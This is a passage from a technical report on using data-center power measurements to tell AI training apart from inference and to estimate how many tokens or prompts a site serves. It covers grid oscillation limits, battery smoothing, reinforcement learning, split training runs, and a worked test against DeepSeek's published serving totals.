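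The evidence for larger batteries is weaker. The studies in Cheerla's review that use site batteries to smooth workload swings all simulate the facility, although some use measured GPU power as an input.

### Why utilities set limits

Large grids have natural rhythms at which groups of generators swing against each other, and a load that repeats at the same rate can build up those swings. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements* (2026) lists the main ones in North America:

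- 0.16 to 0.32 Hz in the eastern grid
- 0.62 to 0.73 Hz in Texas
- 0.20 to 0.90 Hz in the western grid

All of these frequencies overlap with plausible training cadences. Turbine shafts have higher natural frequencies. In an ESIG simulation, a data center's power swung mainly at 1 Hz but also had a 50 MW component at 14 Hz, which matched the natural frequency of a nearby generator's shaft. The twisting force on the shaft grew to four times its rated value, enough to damage the shaft.

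Resonance also affects how far away an observer can detect a cycle. The swings from Dominion's 100 MW site faded within a few substations, but a cycle that matches one of the grid's natural frequencies can travel much further. In 2019, a faulty steam turbine in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz, which still measured 50 MW in New England and lasted 18 minutes. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and proposes checking a job's step time against the grid's natural frequencies before the job starts.

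In one model of the New England grid, a cluster whose training steps last 1.67 seconds matches the grid's main oscillation. With light damping, the largest safe cluster at that step time is 66,900 H100 GPUs. Changing the step time by less than a second makes the effect on grid frequency 7.4 times smaller. If grid operators start checking clusters for this match, a site may change its cadence to comply, so a new cadence would not always mean a new model.

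### What the limits leave visible of a 300 MW run

Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, sets one of the more precise limits on power oscillation. According to Cheerla, it allows at most 10 MW of oscillation at a site's grid connection between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz, with the limit applied separately to each 0.1 Hz band. Fuller (2026), an engineer at the company, explains in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* that the lower-frequency limit protects against swings between generators and the higher-frequency limit protects turbine shafts.

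Suppose a run draws 300 MW while computing and drops by 30% for three tenths of each one-second step. Its power swings by 90 MW, and its 1 Hz spectral line has an amplitude (the distance from the middle of the cycle to its peak) of 46 MW. To meet the 10 MW limit, the operator must cut that amplitude by 78%. Chaudhary and colleagues assume a much deeper drop, from full power almost to idle, which would raise the amplitude to 96 MW and the required cut to 90%.

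The limit allows the same 10 MW line to remain whatever the starting point. Cheerla does not specify whether the 10 MW is an amplitude or a full swing from peak to trough. If it is a full swing, the remaining amplitude is 5 MW. Random variation in step length spreads the line over about 0.06 Hz, according to a formula from Kimpson and colleagues, so most of it would usually fall within one or two of the 0.1 Hz bands.

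Other grid companies measure the change in power over a few seconds. The table is based on the assumption that a smoothed cycle is roughly a sine wave, whose amplitude is half its swing.

| Rule | What it allows | Largest 1 Hz amplitude left from the 300 MW run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Anything | 46 MW |
| American Transmission Company, sites over 200 MW | Swings of up to 25 MW within five seconds | About 12.5 MW |
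| Southern Company | 10 MW in each 0.1 Hz band | 10 MW, or 5 MW if the limit means peak to trough |
| Texas proposal | Repeated changes of up to 10 MW within five seconds | About 5 MW |
| Alberta draft | A total change of 0.16 MW | About 0.08 MW |

A meter could easily detect the 5 to 12.5 MW cycles. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, random meter noise is about 0.5% of the average reading, or 1.4 MW for this run. Over a 16-second frame with 20 readings a second, that noise would typically look like a cycle of about 0.15 MW. Southern Company's limit allows a cycle more than 30 times as large, even under the stricter interpretation. Alberta's draft allows a cycle only about half as large as the one produced by noise, so a single frame would not show it.

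The Dominion recordings support this conclusion. They show swings of 10 to 15 MW, which correspond to an amplitude of at most 9.5 MW, and synchrophasor data were good enough to trace the swings to one site. These swings would meet Southern Company's limit if that limit refers to amplitude.

Other equipment on the site affects detection more than meter noise does. In simulations, the facility detector worked well when smoothing removed half of the power swing near the cadence, but it missed many runs when smoothing removed 90%. Southern Company's limit requires a reduction of 78 to 89% for the 300 MW run, between those two cases. The comparison is loose because the simulations weakened only a narrow range of frequencies, while real smoothing would also weaken fluctuations at surrounding frequencies.

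With the same 30% drop, a run of up to about 65 MW would stay within Southern Company's 10 MW limit without smoothing. An operator may also smooth far more than a utility requires, as Meta did, so the limits do not guarantee that an inspector will see a visible line. ESIG recommends that grid companies not permit such oscillations at all, and its suggested remedies include storage and filler work. If grid companies follow that advice, a flat power curve will be normal at a training site.

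### Measuring on the chips' side of the storage

When storage smooths the power drawn from the grid, the cycle still exists between the storage and the chips. In the earlier run, which alternates between 100 and 70 MW, ideal storage would keep the grid supply steady at the 91 MW average by adding 9 MW during the high phase and absorbing 21 MW during the low phase. A meter between the storage and the chips would record the full 30 MW swing. So would a meter on the storage's own connection, where the flow changes from 9 MW out to 21 MW in.

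Kimpson and colleagues therefore suggest that an inspector move the meter or add a second one. This is easy if one battery serves the whole site or a row of racks. If the storage sits inside each rack's power supply, as in NVIDIA's design, the inspector needs many meters, and they have to go inside the racks too.

Filler work and minimum power settings make the chips themselves draw steady power, so every meter on the supply shows a steady load. An inspector would need other evidence, such as the smoothing system's declared settings or signals from inside the GPU. The published tests of telemetry and current probes do not show how well those methods work while filler calculations run alongside training.

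As a side effect, smoothing helps an observer slightly, because a heavily smoothed training site may be steadier from second to second than a serving site, whose load still varies with requests. But ordinary data centers can be just as steady.

### Training that follows the grid's needs

Some operators also reduce their power draw for minutes or hours when the grid is short of supply, a practice known as demand response. Training suits this better than live serving because, as Mughees and colleagues explain, a company can slow or pause a training job and finish it later, but it generally cannot delay users' requests without breaking its promises about response time.

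In 2025, the startup Emerald AI tried this on a cluster of 256 GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona. Its software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours during peak demand while keeping jobs within agreed performance limits. The cluster draws well under 1 MW, so the trial tested the control software more than the effect on a grid. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports later work with Emerald AI, the utility National Grid and the cloud company Nebius on AI data centers that reduce power at peak times while protecting priority jobs. Its example of a sudden peak is halftime in a 2021 England–Germany football match, when people across Britain switched on kettles and demand rose by about 1,000 MW.

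A training site that takes part no longer has a flat hourly record. A 25% cut for three hours lowers the day's average by only 3%, but it is obvious in hourly data. The timing of the cut helps explain it, because it coincides with stress on the grid, when a serving site's demand may well be high. If the site responds every day, for example to avoid expensive evening power, its record could look like a daily usage curve. An analyst would need to compare the record with electricity prices and grid alerts as well as users' habits.

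A lower power limit may also change the cadence, because it slows the GPU's arithmetic and so lengthens the training step, though not in proportion. Meta found that a GB200's memory speed stayed the same when the power limit fell from 1,200 to 1,000 watts and was 15% lower at 800 watts. A detector that tracks the line as its frequency changes should still work, provided the line stays within the band it searches.

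Routine power management can also cause drops of several percent that last a few minutes. When the load on part of Meta's distribution equipment reaches 97% of its limit, a program called Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs supplied by that equipment. In one test, a high-priority job ran for one minute, but the limits on other jobs lasted six minutes longer and cut the average power of the servers running them by about 7%. In a synchronized job, power also falls on servers that have to wait for the slowed ones.

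Limits on how fast power may change could obscure another sign of training, the sharp drop in demand when a job fails. ESIG gives Alberta's limit as 10 MW a minute. At that rate, a 300 MW job would take about half an hour to reach full power. If the rule also covered interruptions, demand could fall by at most 170 MW during a 17-minute failure, and the drop would be gradual.

### Reinforcement learning

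Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and a weight update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, with the same prefill and decode as serving users. This step often takes most of the training time, partly because a few very long answers can delay the weight update.

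Suppose all the GPUs in a cluster alternate between seven minutes of writing answers and three minutes of updating weights. The cycle repeats every ten minutes, or at 0.0017 Hz, which is far below the band that the simulated facility detector searches. Power might also fall toward the end of each writing phase, as the last long answers finish and more GPUs sit idle. A meter that takes one reading a minute could record this pattern, but scheduled batch inference might produce a similar one.

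The training phase could still produce a cadence near 1 Hz, but only if it contains enough regular steps. A phase with many updates would look like a short piece of ordinary training, while one with only a few large updates might show only the small batches repeating within each update.

Evidence of intermittent training can still add up over a day. In the test by Kimpson and colleagues that combines five-minute windows, one window that outscores all the reference windows offsets about ten average inference windows. If each ten-minute cycle produced even one such window, the test would quickly raise an alarm. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, because their simulated site did not include reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp did not record any reinforcement learning with their current probe either.

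Other systems write answers and update weights at the same time on separate groups of GPUs. If a fifth of a 300 MW site updates weights, that 60 MW of synchronized training would produce a 1 Hz oscillation of about 9 MW, within Southern Company's limit. The rest of the site would look like a serving cluster with unusually steady demand. An inspector who checked 21 GPUs at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one from the training group.

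Labeling each chip correctly is therefore not enough to classify the site. During a reinforcement learning run, a classifier could correctly mark 80% of the GPUs as doing inference, even though all of them are contributing to training. Any agreement that limits training would have to specify whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts toward the limit.

### Training spread across sites

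A company can also train one model at several sites without synchronizing them at every step. Each site might train its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, which greatly reduces the data they exchange. The GPUs within each site still synchronize at every step, so each site's power draw keeps its regular rhythm.

The combined signal is weaker when the sites are not synchronized. If the 300 MW run were split equally among four sites, each would have a 1 Hz line of about 12 MW. Together these would add up to 46 MW on the grid if the sites ran in lockstep, but typically only 23 MW if their timing were unrelated. Slightly different cadences would make the total rise and fall. A meter at each site would still measure that site's full signal, while a meter covering the whole region would lose about half of the combined signal.

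The sites would still occasionally pause at the same time if they all stopped to combine their results. With 500 one-second steps between exchanges, a pause would come about every eight minutes. If it lasted several seconds, a utility's routine monitoring could record it at several substations, much like a shared checkpoint. There might be no pause if the software exchanges data while training continues.

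Choukse and colleagues call for research into less synchronized training because it would be easier on the grid. They suggest letting GPUs work without waiting for each other, or staggering their schedules. Either change could weaken the single-site cadence that the facility detector depends on. But they note that training with delayed weight updates can reduce accuracy or slow learning. Developers may therefore not adopt it for the grid's sake alone while smoothing slows training by only a few percent.

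### Batch inference and prefill pools

Some inference could cause false alarms because it is more regular than live serving. Bulk jobs, such as evaluating a model on thousands of stored questions, always have more work waiting. A pool of servers that runs only prefill for a busy service can also repeat similar passes without a break. Kimpson and colleagues warn that both might have a cycle like that of training, though they did not measure one.

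The risk is greatest close to the chips, where some inference has shown repeating patterns and been misclassified by one version of the current-probe classifier. Uptime Institute reports no such pattern at facility scale.

Both findings can be right if the servers' power drops aren't synchronized. Suppose a 300 MW site has 30,000 servers of 10 kW, and each server's power drops by 30% once a second, as in the training example. If the drops were synchronized, they would produce a 46 MW line at 1 Hz. If their timing were unrelated, the line would typically be 46 MW divided by √30,000, or about 0.27 MW. Small differences in how often each server's power drops would spread even that over several frequencies.

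A regular pattern on each server can therefore imitate training at a facility meter only if the servers also stay in step. A scheduler could cause this by sending out each new batch only when every server has finished the last one. Bulk jobs rarely need such coordination, since stored questions don't depend on one another, but software might do it anyway for convenience. An inspector could ask the operator to run its usual batch jobs while the meter records, and use the readings to set the alarm threshold.

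### Sites that train and serve

The same hardware can run both training and inference. Meta planned the power supply of its 83,000-GPU cluster around large training runs, the most demanding case, but expected to use the cluster for inference as well. A company can divide such a site between the two, or switch servers from one to the other at night, as DeepSeek has described doing.

Whether a small training run would show at a mixed site depends mainly on how much the serving load fluctuates. Suppose 30 MW of a 300 MW site is training. The run's 1 Hz line has an amplitude of 4.6 MW. Suppose also that the other 27,000 servers each vary by 58% of their average power, as in the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, and that they vary independently. Their total then varies by about 1 MW, spread over many frequencies, so the training run's line would stand out clearly.

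Kimpson and colleagues deliberately assumed far noisier inference. On their figures, 270 MW of serving would fluctuate by about 108 MW, which would hide a 4.6 MW line in any single 16-second frame. Correlation between servers could bring a real site closer to that case, but showing how much closer would require measurements from large serving sites.

Training is easier to detect when a site alternates between training and inference than when it runs both at once. Eight hours of training at night contain 96 five-minute windows, and in the simulations a single window was usually enough to detect a dominant run. An inspector has to analyze each window separately, because one spectrum for the whole day would mix the training cadence with 16 hours of serving.

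### Cycles from the GPU's own controls

A GPU can produce a slow cycle in its power draw by itself. When Kimpson and colleagues recorded the power of a single NVIDIA A100, they found a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that they attribute to the card's own power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or the load was constant. Because inference load varies, a card that only serves requests could show the same cycle, within the frequency band that the facility detector searches.

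The line should matter less as more GPUs share a meter, because nothing synchronizes their controllers. If the cycle had an amplitude of 20 watts on each of 80,000 GPUs, the combined amplitude would be 1.6 MW with the cards in step, but about 6 kW with unrelated timing. The Dominion site's 0.4 Hz pattern falls in the same frequency range, but its swings of 10 to 15 MW are far too large to come from unsynchronized controllers.

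The problem is more serious for a meter on one rack, because the unsynchronized total from 72 GPUs is still about 12% of what it would be in lockstep, compared with 0.4% for 80,000. Kimpson and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from gravitational-wave research, where scientists catalogue the lines their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. An inspector could make a similar list for each facility, but would need access to its hardware and might have to update the list when the operator installs a new type of GPU.

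## Estimating how much a site serves from its power draw

Once an analyst has decided that a site serves users, the next step is to estimate how much it serves. The calculation starts with the energy the site uses in a day. The analyst takes away the part that goes to cooling, idle machines, training and other work, then divides the rest by the energy each token needs:

tokens per day = (E / PUE − E_idle − E_training − E_other) / e.

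Here E is the site's energy, PUE is its power usage effectiveness, and e is the computing equipment's energy per token. To count requests instead of tokens, the analyst divides by energy per request. A power meter supplies only E, so most of the error comes from the other terms.

### From 80 MW to a number of prompts

A site that averages 80 MW uses 1,920 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. In 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). If every prompt used that much, the site would serve 8 billion prompts a day, or 800 million at 2.4 Wh each.

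Both figures assume that the whole site is serving. The table changes that assumption while keeping the site's average at 80 MW.

| Training | Extra idle servers | Left for serving | Prompts a day at 0.24 Wh | Prompts a day at 2.4 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0 MW | 80 MW | 8.0 billion | 800 million |
| 0 MW | 16 MW | 64 MW | 6.4 billion | 640 million |
| 40 MW | 0 MW | 40 MW | 4.0 billion | 400 million |
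| 40 MW | 16 MW | 24 MW | 2.4 billion | 240 million |
| 64 MW | 8 MW | 8 MW | 800 million | 80 million |

The estimates differ a hundredfold, although the daily energy total would be the same in every row. A spectral line could show that the site is also training, but the analyst can work out training's share of the power from the line's height only if they know how deep the dips in power are.

The table has a column for "extra" idle servers because Google's figure already includes some spare capacity. Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* attributes 58% of the energy to AI chips, 24% to ordinary processors and memory, and 18% to spare machines and the data center itself. An analyst who uses 0.24 Wh should therefore divide the site's whole energy by it, without first subtracting cooling. Many published measurements cover only the GPUs, so an analyst who uses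 one of those should first subtract the energy used by everything else. For example, the chips account for about 0.14 Wh of Google's figure, and dividing the full 1,920 MWh by that would give nearly 14 billion prompts, 72% too many.

### Why a typical prompt is the wrong divisor

Total energy equals the number of requests times the mean energy per request, but Google published a median. The mean can be far above the median because a small share of requests needs a great deal of computing. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models a mix of six kinds of request, from general chat to hard problem solving. In the model, the median request used 0.297 Wh, the mean was 0.797 Wh, and the most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity.

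By their median, the 80 MW site handles 6.5 billion requests a day. By their mean, it handles 2.4 billion. The mean in turn depends on what people ask for:

| If every request were | Mean energy | Requests a day at 80 MW |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.261 Wh | 7.4 billion |
| A question about a long document | 0.319 Wh | 6.0 billion |
| Reasoning | 1.601 Wh | 1.2 billion |
| Hard problem solving | 5.464 Wh | 350 million |

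These results come from a model that Garland and Heneghan based on four open model designs running on H200 servers, with a mix of requests they chose themselves. The model predicted serving speed to within a factor of two in 12 of 13 published tests that they had not used to fit it. That is good for this kind of estimate, but a factor of two is still the difference between 1.2 and 2.4 billion requests.

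Their model also shows how much of a site's power never reaches a server that is working on a request. They multiply the energy of active servers by 1.31 to allow for uneven demand over the day, network equipment and spare capacity, and then by the PUE. With a PUE of 1.2, only 51 of the 80 MW goes to active servers. As the PUE rises from 1.05 to 1.40, the range they consider plausible, that falls from 58 to 44 MW. Other published values vary similarly, with Vercellino and colleagues putting computing equipment at up to 90% of a site's load and Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assuming a PUE of 1.45, or 69%. Still, cooling is a fairly small source of error compared with the energy per request.

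Not every request is typed by a person. Mytton notes that Google does not precisely define a prompt, and an agent can turn one message into many model calls. Garland and Heneghan calculate that multiplying a typical figure for electricity per prompt by the number of prompts users can see underestimates electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 now, and by about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. An analyst who divided a site's electricity use by the same figure would overestimate the number of user prompts by the same factors.

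Published figures also go out of date quickly. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months. Applying the older figure to the 80 MW site at the end of that year would have given an estimate of about 240 million prompts instead of 8 billion. Google still relied on the May 2025 analysis on its sustainability site in 2026. Efficiency has probably improved since then, but longer reasoning and more agents raise the energy per prompt, so 0.24 Wh could now be too high or too low.

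The *CLEER Dashboard*, updated in September 2026, estimates energy per token for models whose owners publish nothing. Its makers measured open models in more than 2,400 test runs, then estimated each closed model's energy per token from the open models that perform most like it. That is probably the best an outsider can do, but two models that perform alike for users may use different amounts of energy per token because they run on different chips and in different batch sizes.

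### What moves the energy per token

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent measurements, covering 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. For language models, they measured the GPUs' energy use once the batch was full and divided it by the number of output tokens, so the energy per output token includes the energy used to process prompts. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) adds a test of Llama 3 405B, a much larger model than most people can run.

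| What changes | Effect on GPU energy per output token | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small batch to large batch | 3 to 5 times lower | Chung and colleagues |
| Model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, to one that uses all of its 32 billion | 3.6 times higher | Chung and colleagues |
| Conversation to reasoning, same model | 2.1 times higher | Chung and colleagues |
| H100 to B200 | Typically 35% lower, but anywhere from 82% lower to 53% higher | Chung and colleagues |
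| 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, batches of 8 to 16 | Typically 30% higher | Chung and colleagues |
| 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, batches of 65 to 256 | Typically 11% lower | Chung and colleagues |
| 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, Llama 3 405B | About 30% lower | *TokenPowerBench* |

Batch size matters because one reading of the model's weights serves every request in the batch. Batch size also explains much of the effect of the other factors. A single B200 running Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning tasks, because the longer reasoning answers left more stored results in memory. At these full batches, each token took 0.151 joules for conversation and 0.312 joules for reasoning. Reasoning answers were also 11 times as long, so a whole answer took 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh), 23 times the 95 joules (0.03 Wh) for a conversational answer.

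Formats with fewer bits per number allow faster arithmetic and use less memory, but converting the numbers takes extra work. In a small batch, the extra work outweighs the savings, so an analyst who learns that a company has switched to 8-bit numbers cannot be sure that its energy per token has fallen.

Long prompts weaken the benefit of batching. When Vellaisamy and colleagues had a small model write 10-token answers, putting 16 requests in a batch cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 512 tokens of context, but by a factor of only 1.17 with about 4,000. As answers get longer, energy per token first falls and then rises. It falls because the energy used to read the prompt is spread over more tokens, and rises because the chip must read more stored results to produce each new token. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives a formula for the answer length at which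 the two effects balance. For a 16-token prompt, that length is about 64 tokens for a model with 1.7 billion weights and about 128 for one with 8 billion.

Two chips with the same power rating can also serve very different numbers of tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ran at 74 tokens a second per GPU when each user had to receive 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 under the same requirement. The H200 is mainly an H100 with more and faster memory, though the two tests also used different serving software. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 for the newer B300, which draws more power per chip. Requiring fast answers probably hurts the H100 most, because it forces small batches. This is why Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, treats a throughput figure as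 incomplete unless it states the kind of workload and how many requests run at once.

A site may serve video as well as text. In tests by Chung and colleagues, generating one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules (7 to 322 Wh). For a service that handles both chat and video, an average energy per request is meaningful only if the analyst knows the mix.

Someone who knows all these things can predict energy fairly easily. *TokenJoule* (2026) predicts the energy of inference with an average error of 3.4% on one GPU, 6.8% on several, and 9.5% when compared with another group's measurements. An outside observer has to infer the workload from the energy instead, and many different workloads use the same amount.

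### Why one power trace fits many workloads

Kimpson and colleagues work out how loose that reverse step is in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They describe a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is overhead such as idle draw and cooling. The meter shows P, while the other three quantities remain unknown. If r is twice as high and F half as high, the meter reads the same.

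On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of differences in number format. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and overhead could be from 60 to 101 watts. A reading of 300 watts could therefore correspond to anywhere from 91 trillion to 218 trillion operations a second.

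An analyst also has to account for idle power. When the researchers divided a calculation's total energy by its number of operations, the result was about 50% higher than the extra energy each added operation used, because the total included power the card would have drawn anyway. The analyst has to divide a site's power draw by the lower figure if idle power has been subtracted, and by the higher figure otherwise.

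The paper mainly considers an operator who declares some work to an inspector and may be running more. Its uncertainty measure, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power record cannot rule out, divided by the most the machine could do in that time in the declared number format. The undeclared work has to fit within both the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work and the overhead used, and the machine's spare time. β is the smaller of these two limits, taken in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because the undeclared work may use a format that the machine runs faster than the declared one.

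Each piece of extra information lowers the bound:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also how much energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles one of two measured pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the GPU had work loaded throughout, which narrows the range of its overhead | 0.059 |

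The first reduction in the bound is the hardest to achieve. Rerunning the work on the inspector's own chips helps only if the inspector knows what clock speed the operator used, and nobody has a deployable way to check that. Without such a check, the bound stays near 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's and operator's chips differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s agreed that closely, but with hardware from different vendors the bound might be about 0.54. The third row is an assumption about the operator's aims, so no measurement can supply it.

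These are upper limits that a real operator might not reach. In a practical test, runs passed the energy check with undeclared work equal to as much as 41% of capacity.

With β at 1.16, 10,000 A100s could carry out 10²⁶ undeclared operations in about 320 days. The United States once required companies to report training runs above that number of operations. With β at 0.059, it would take about 17 years. These estimates simply multiply the bound for one GPU by the number of GPUs, which goes further than Kimpson and colleagues do. They measured single GPUs and give no bound for a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to divide work among the chips.

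A faster meter would not shrink β, since in their model only total energy carries information about the total number of operations.

Estimating tokens adds another unknown, the number of weights the model uses for each token. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per weight used, according to Garland and Heneghan. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, while Llama 3 405B uses all of its weights. The same number of operations would produce about 11 times as many tokens with R1 as with Llama 3 405B.

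### A test against DeepSeek's figures

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces totals that DeepSeek published for the service running its V3 and R1 models. They cover the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. The service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for China. It processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Stored results let it skip prefill for 342 billion of the input tokens, or 56%.

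DeepSeek did not publish its power draw, so the test has to start with an estimate. H100 servers are rated at 10.2 kW, and *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that busy inference servers draw around 70% of their rating. That gives 7.1 kW per server and 1.6 MW for the service, excluding cooling. Over the day, the service would use 39 MWh, or 0.83 joules per output token. The estimate falls to 0.48 joules if the servers averaged 40% of their rating and rises to 1.07 if they averaged 90%. Such uncertainty is normal for estimates based on rated power. Newkirk and colleagues found that these estimates were wrong by 27 to 37% for training, compared with 11% for a model fitted to measurements.

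An outsider who knows only that the servers used 39 MWh would have to estimate the output. GPUs account for about 60% of a server's power, according to the earlier Microsoft measurement, so the outsider can also use published GPU figures.

| What the outsider assumes | Estimated output | Compared with the real 168 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B on B200s, conversation (0.151 joules per token) | 556 billion | 3.3 times too high |
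| Qwen 3 32B on B200s, reasoning (0.312 joules per token) | 269 billion | 1.6 times too high |
| Small model writing 10-token answers (7.46 joules per token) | 11 billion | 15 times too low |
| DeepSeek's model, with the right share of stored results | 261 billion | 1.6 times too high |
| DeepSeek's model, with no stored results | 172 billion | 2% too high |

The third row comes from Vellaisamy and colleagues, whose model had only about 1 billion weights. Even when it wrote 512 tokens at a time, it used 0.72 joules of GPU energy per token, compared with about 0.5 for DeepSeek's far larger model. Estimates of energy per token based only on a model's size can therefore be badly wrong if the batches differ.

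The last two rows use speeds from the SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which tested DeepSeek's model on 12 servers with eight H100s each. A server doing prefill read 52,300 tokens a second, and a server doing decode wrote 22,300. At those speeds, DeepSeek's day of work would have needed about 3,500 server-hours, but it took 5,442. Real services keep spare capacity for bursts and handle requests that are harder to serve than a benchmark's. SGLang's test used prompts of 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's service had an average of 4,989 tokens of context for each token it wrote.

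The estimate in the last row is nearly perfect only because two errors happen to cancel. Ignoring the stored results overstates the work prefill took, while the benchmark overstates the speed. One close estimate is therefore little reason to trust the method on another day, since the share of stored results can change with the kind of traffic. It was 56% here and 98% for the typical request on Ant Group's platform.

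A site's reported speed also depends on whether it counts tokens whose results were already stored. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a DeepSeek prefill speed of up to 9,213 tokens a second per GPU if those tokens count, and 4,026 if they do not. Power draw follows the lower figure more closely, but a company may well advertise the higher one.

DeepSeek's GPUs each generated an average of about 1,070 tokens a second, at least 14 times the per-GPU throughput that SemiAnalysis later reported for R1 on the very similar H100. DeepSeek served each user only 20 to 22 tokens a second, less than half the benchmark's per-user speed, so it could use much larger batches. An outsider who relied on the benchmark would have underestimated the service's output more than tenfold, even with the right model and nearly the right chip.

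Even an exact token count is not enough to work out the number of requests, because answer length varies by task. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 717 tokens per answer in conversation and 6,988 in reasoning tasks. At those averages, DeepSeek's 168 billion tokens could be 234 million conversational answers or 24 million reasoning answers.

### What the difference between day and night reveals

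DeepSeek ran the service on up to 278 servers when demand was high and moved some of them to research and training at night, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Over the day, an average of 51 of the 278 servers were not serving. If the service used all 278 for 16 hours and a constant smaller number for the other eight, it ran on about 124 servers during those eight hours.

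The shape of the site's power curve depended on what the released servers did. The table assumes a constant 7.1 kW for each busy server and a quarter of that for each idle one.

| Released servers | Average power | Night power with 124 serving | Output if the analyst credits all energy to serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at full power | 1.98 MW | 1.98 MW | 206 billion tokens |
| Sit idle | 1.71 MW | 1.16 MW | 177 billion tokens |
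| Are switched off | 1.62 MW | 0.89 MW | 168 billion tokens |

DeepSeek's description fits the first row best. In that case, an analyst who missed the nightly change would overestimate the day's output by 23%. That error is small compared with the others in this test, but it grows with the share of servers that change jobs.

If a site's power draw falls at night, the size of the fall can help estimate how much of its work follows user traffic, but not how much serving is part of the constant load. For example, an 80 MW site might draw 88 MW by day and 72 MW by night, for 12 hours each. If serving power is proportional to traffic, and night traffic is 17.6% of the daytime level as at Ant Group, then serving this traffic takes 19 MW by day and 3 MW by night. The other 69 MW is constant and could be training, idle machines or bulk inference. At Garland and Heneghan's mean of 0.797 Wh per request,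 the site handles about 340 million live requests a day.

But Ant Group's GPU power fell by only about 20% at night, far less than its traffic did. A site that behaved the same way could show the 16 MW drop while using all of its power for serving. It would then handle 2.4 billion requests a day, seven times the earlier estimate. Neither estimate is a firm limit, because cooling and short training jobs can also follow a daily cycle.

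Estimating the number of requests served means dividing the site's energy use by the energy per request. An analyst also can't infer that divisor from the daily swing in power draw, because energy per request changes over the day. If Ant Group's requests were alike at all hours, each one used about 4.5 times as much GPU energy at night as by day.
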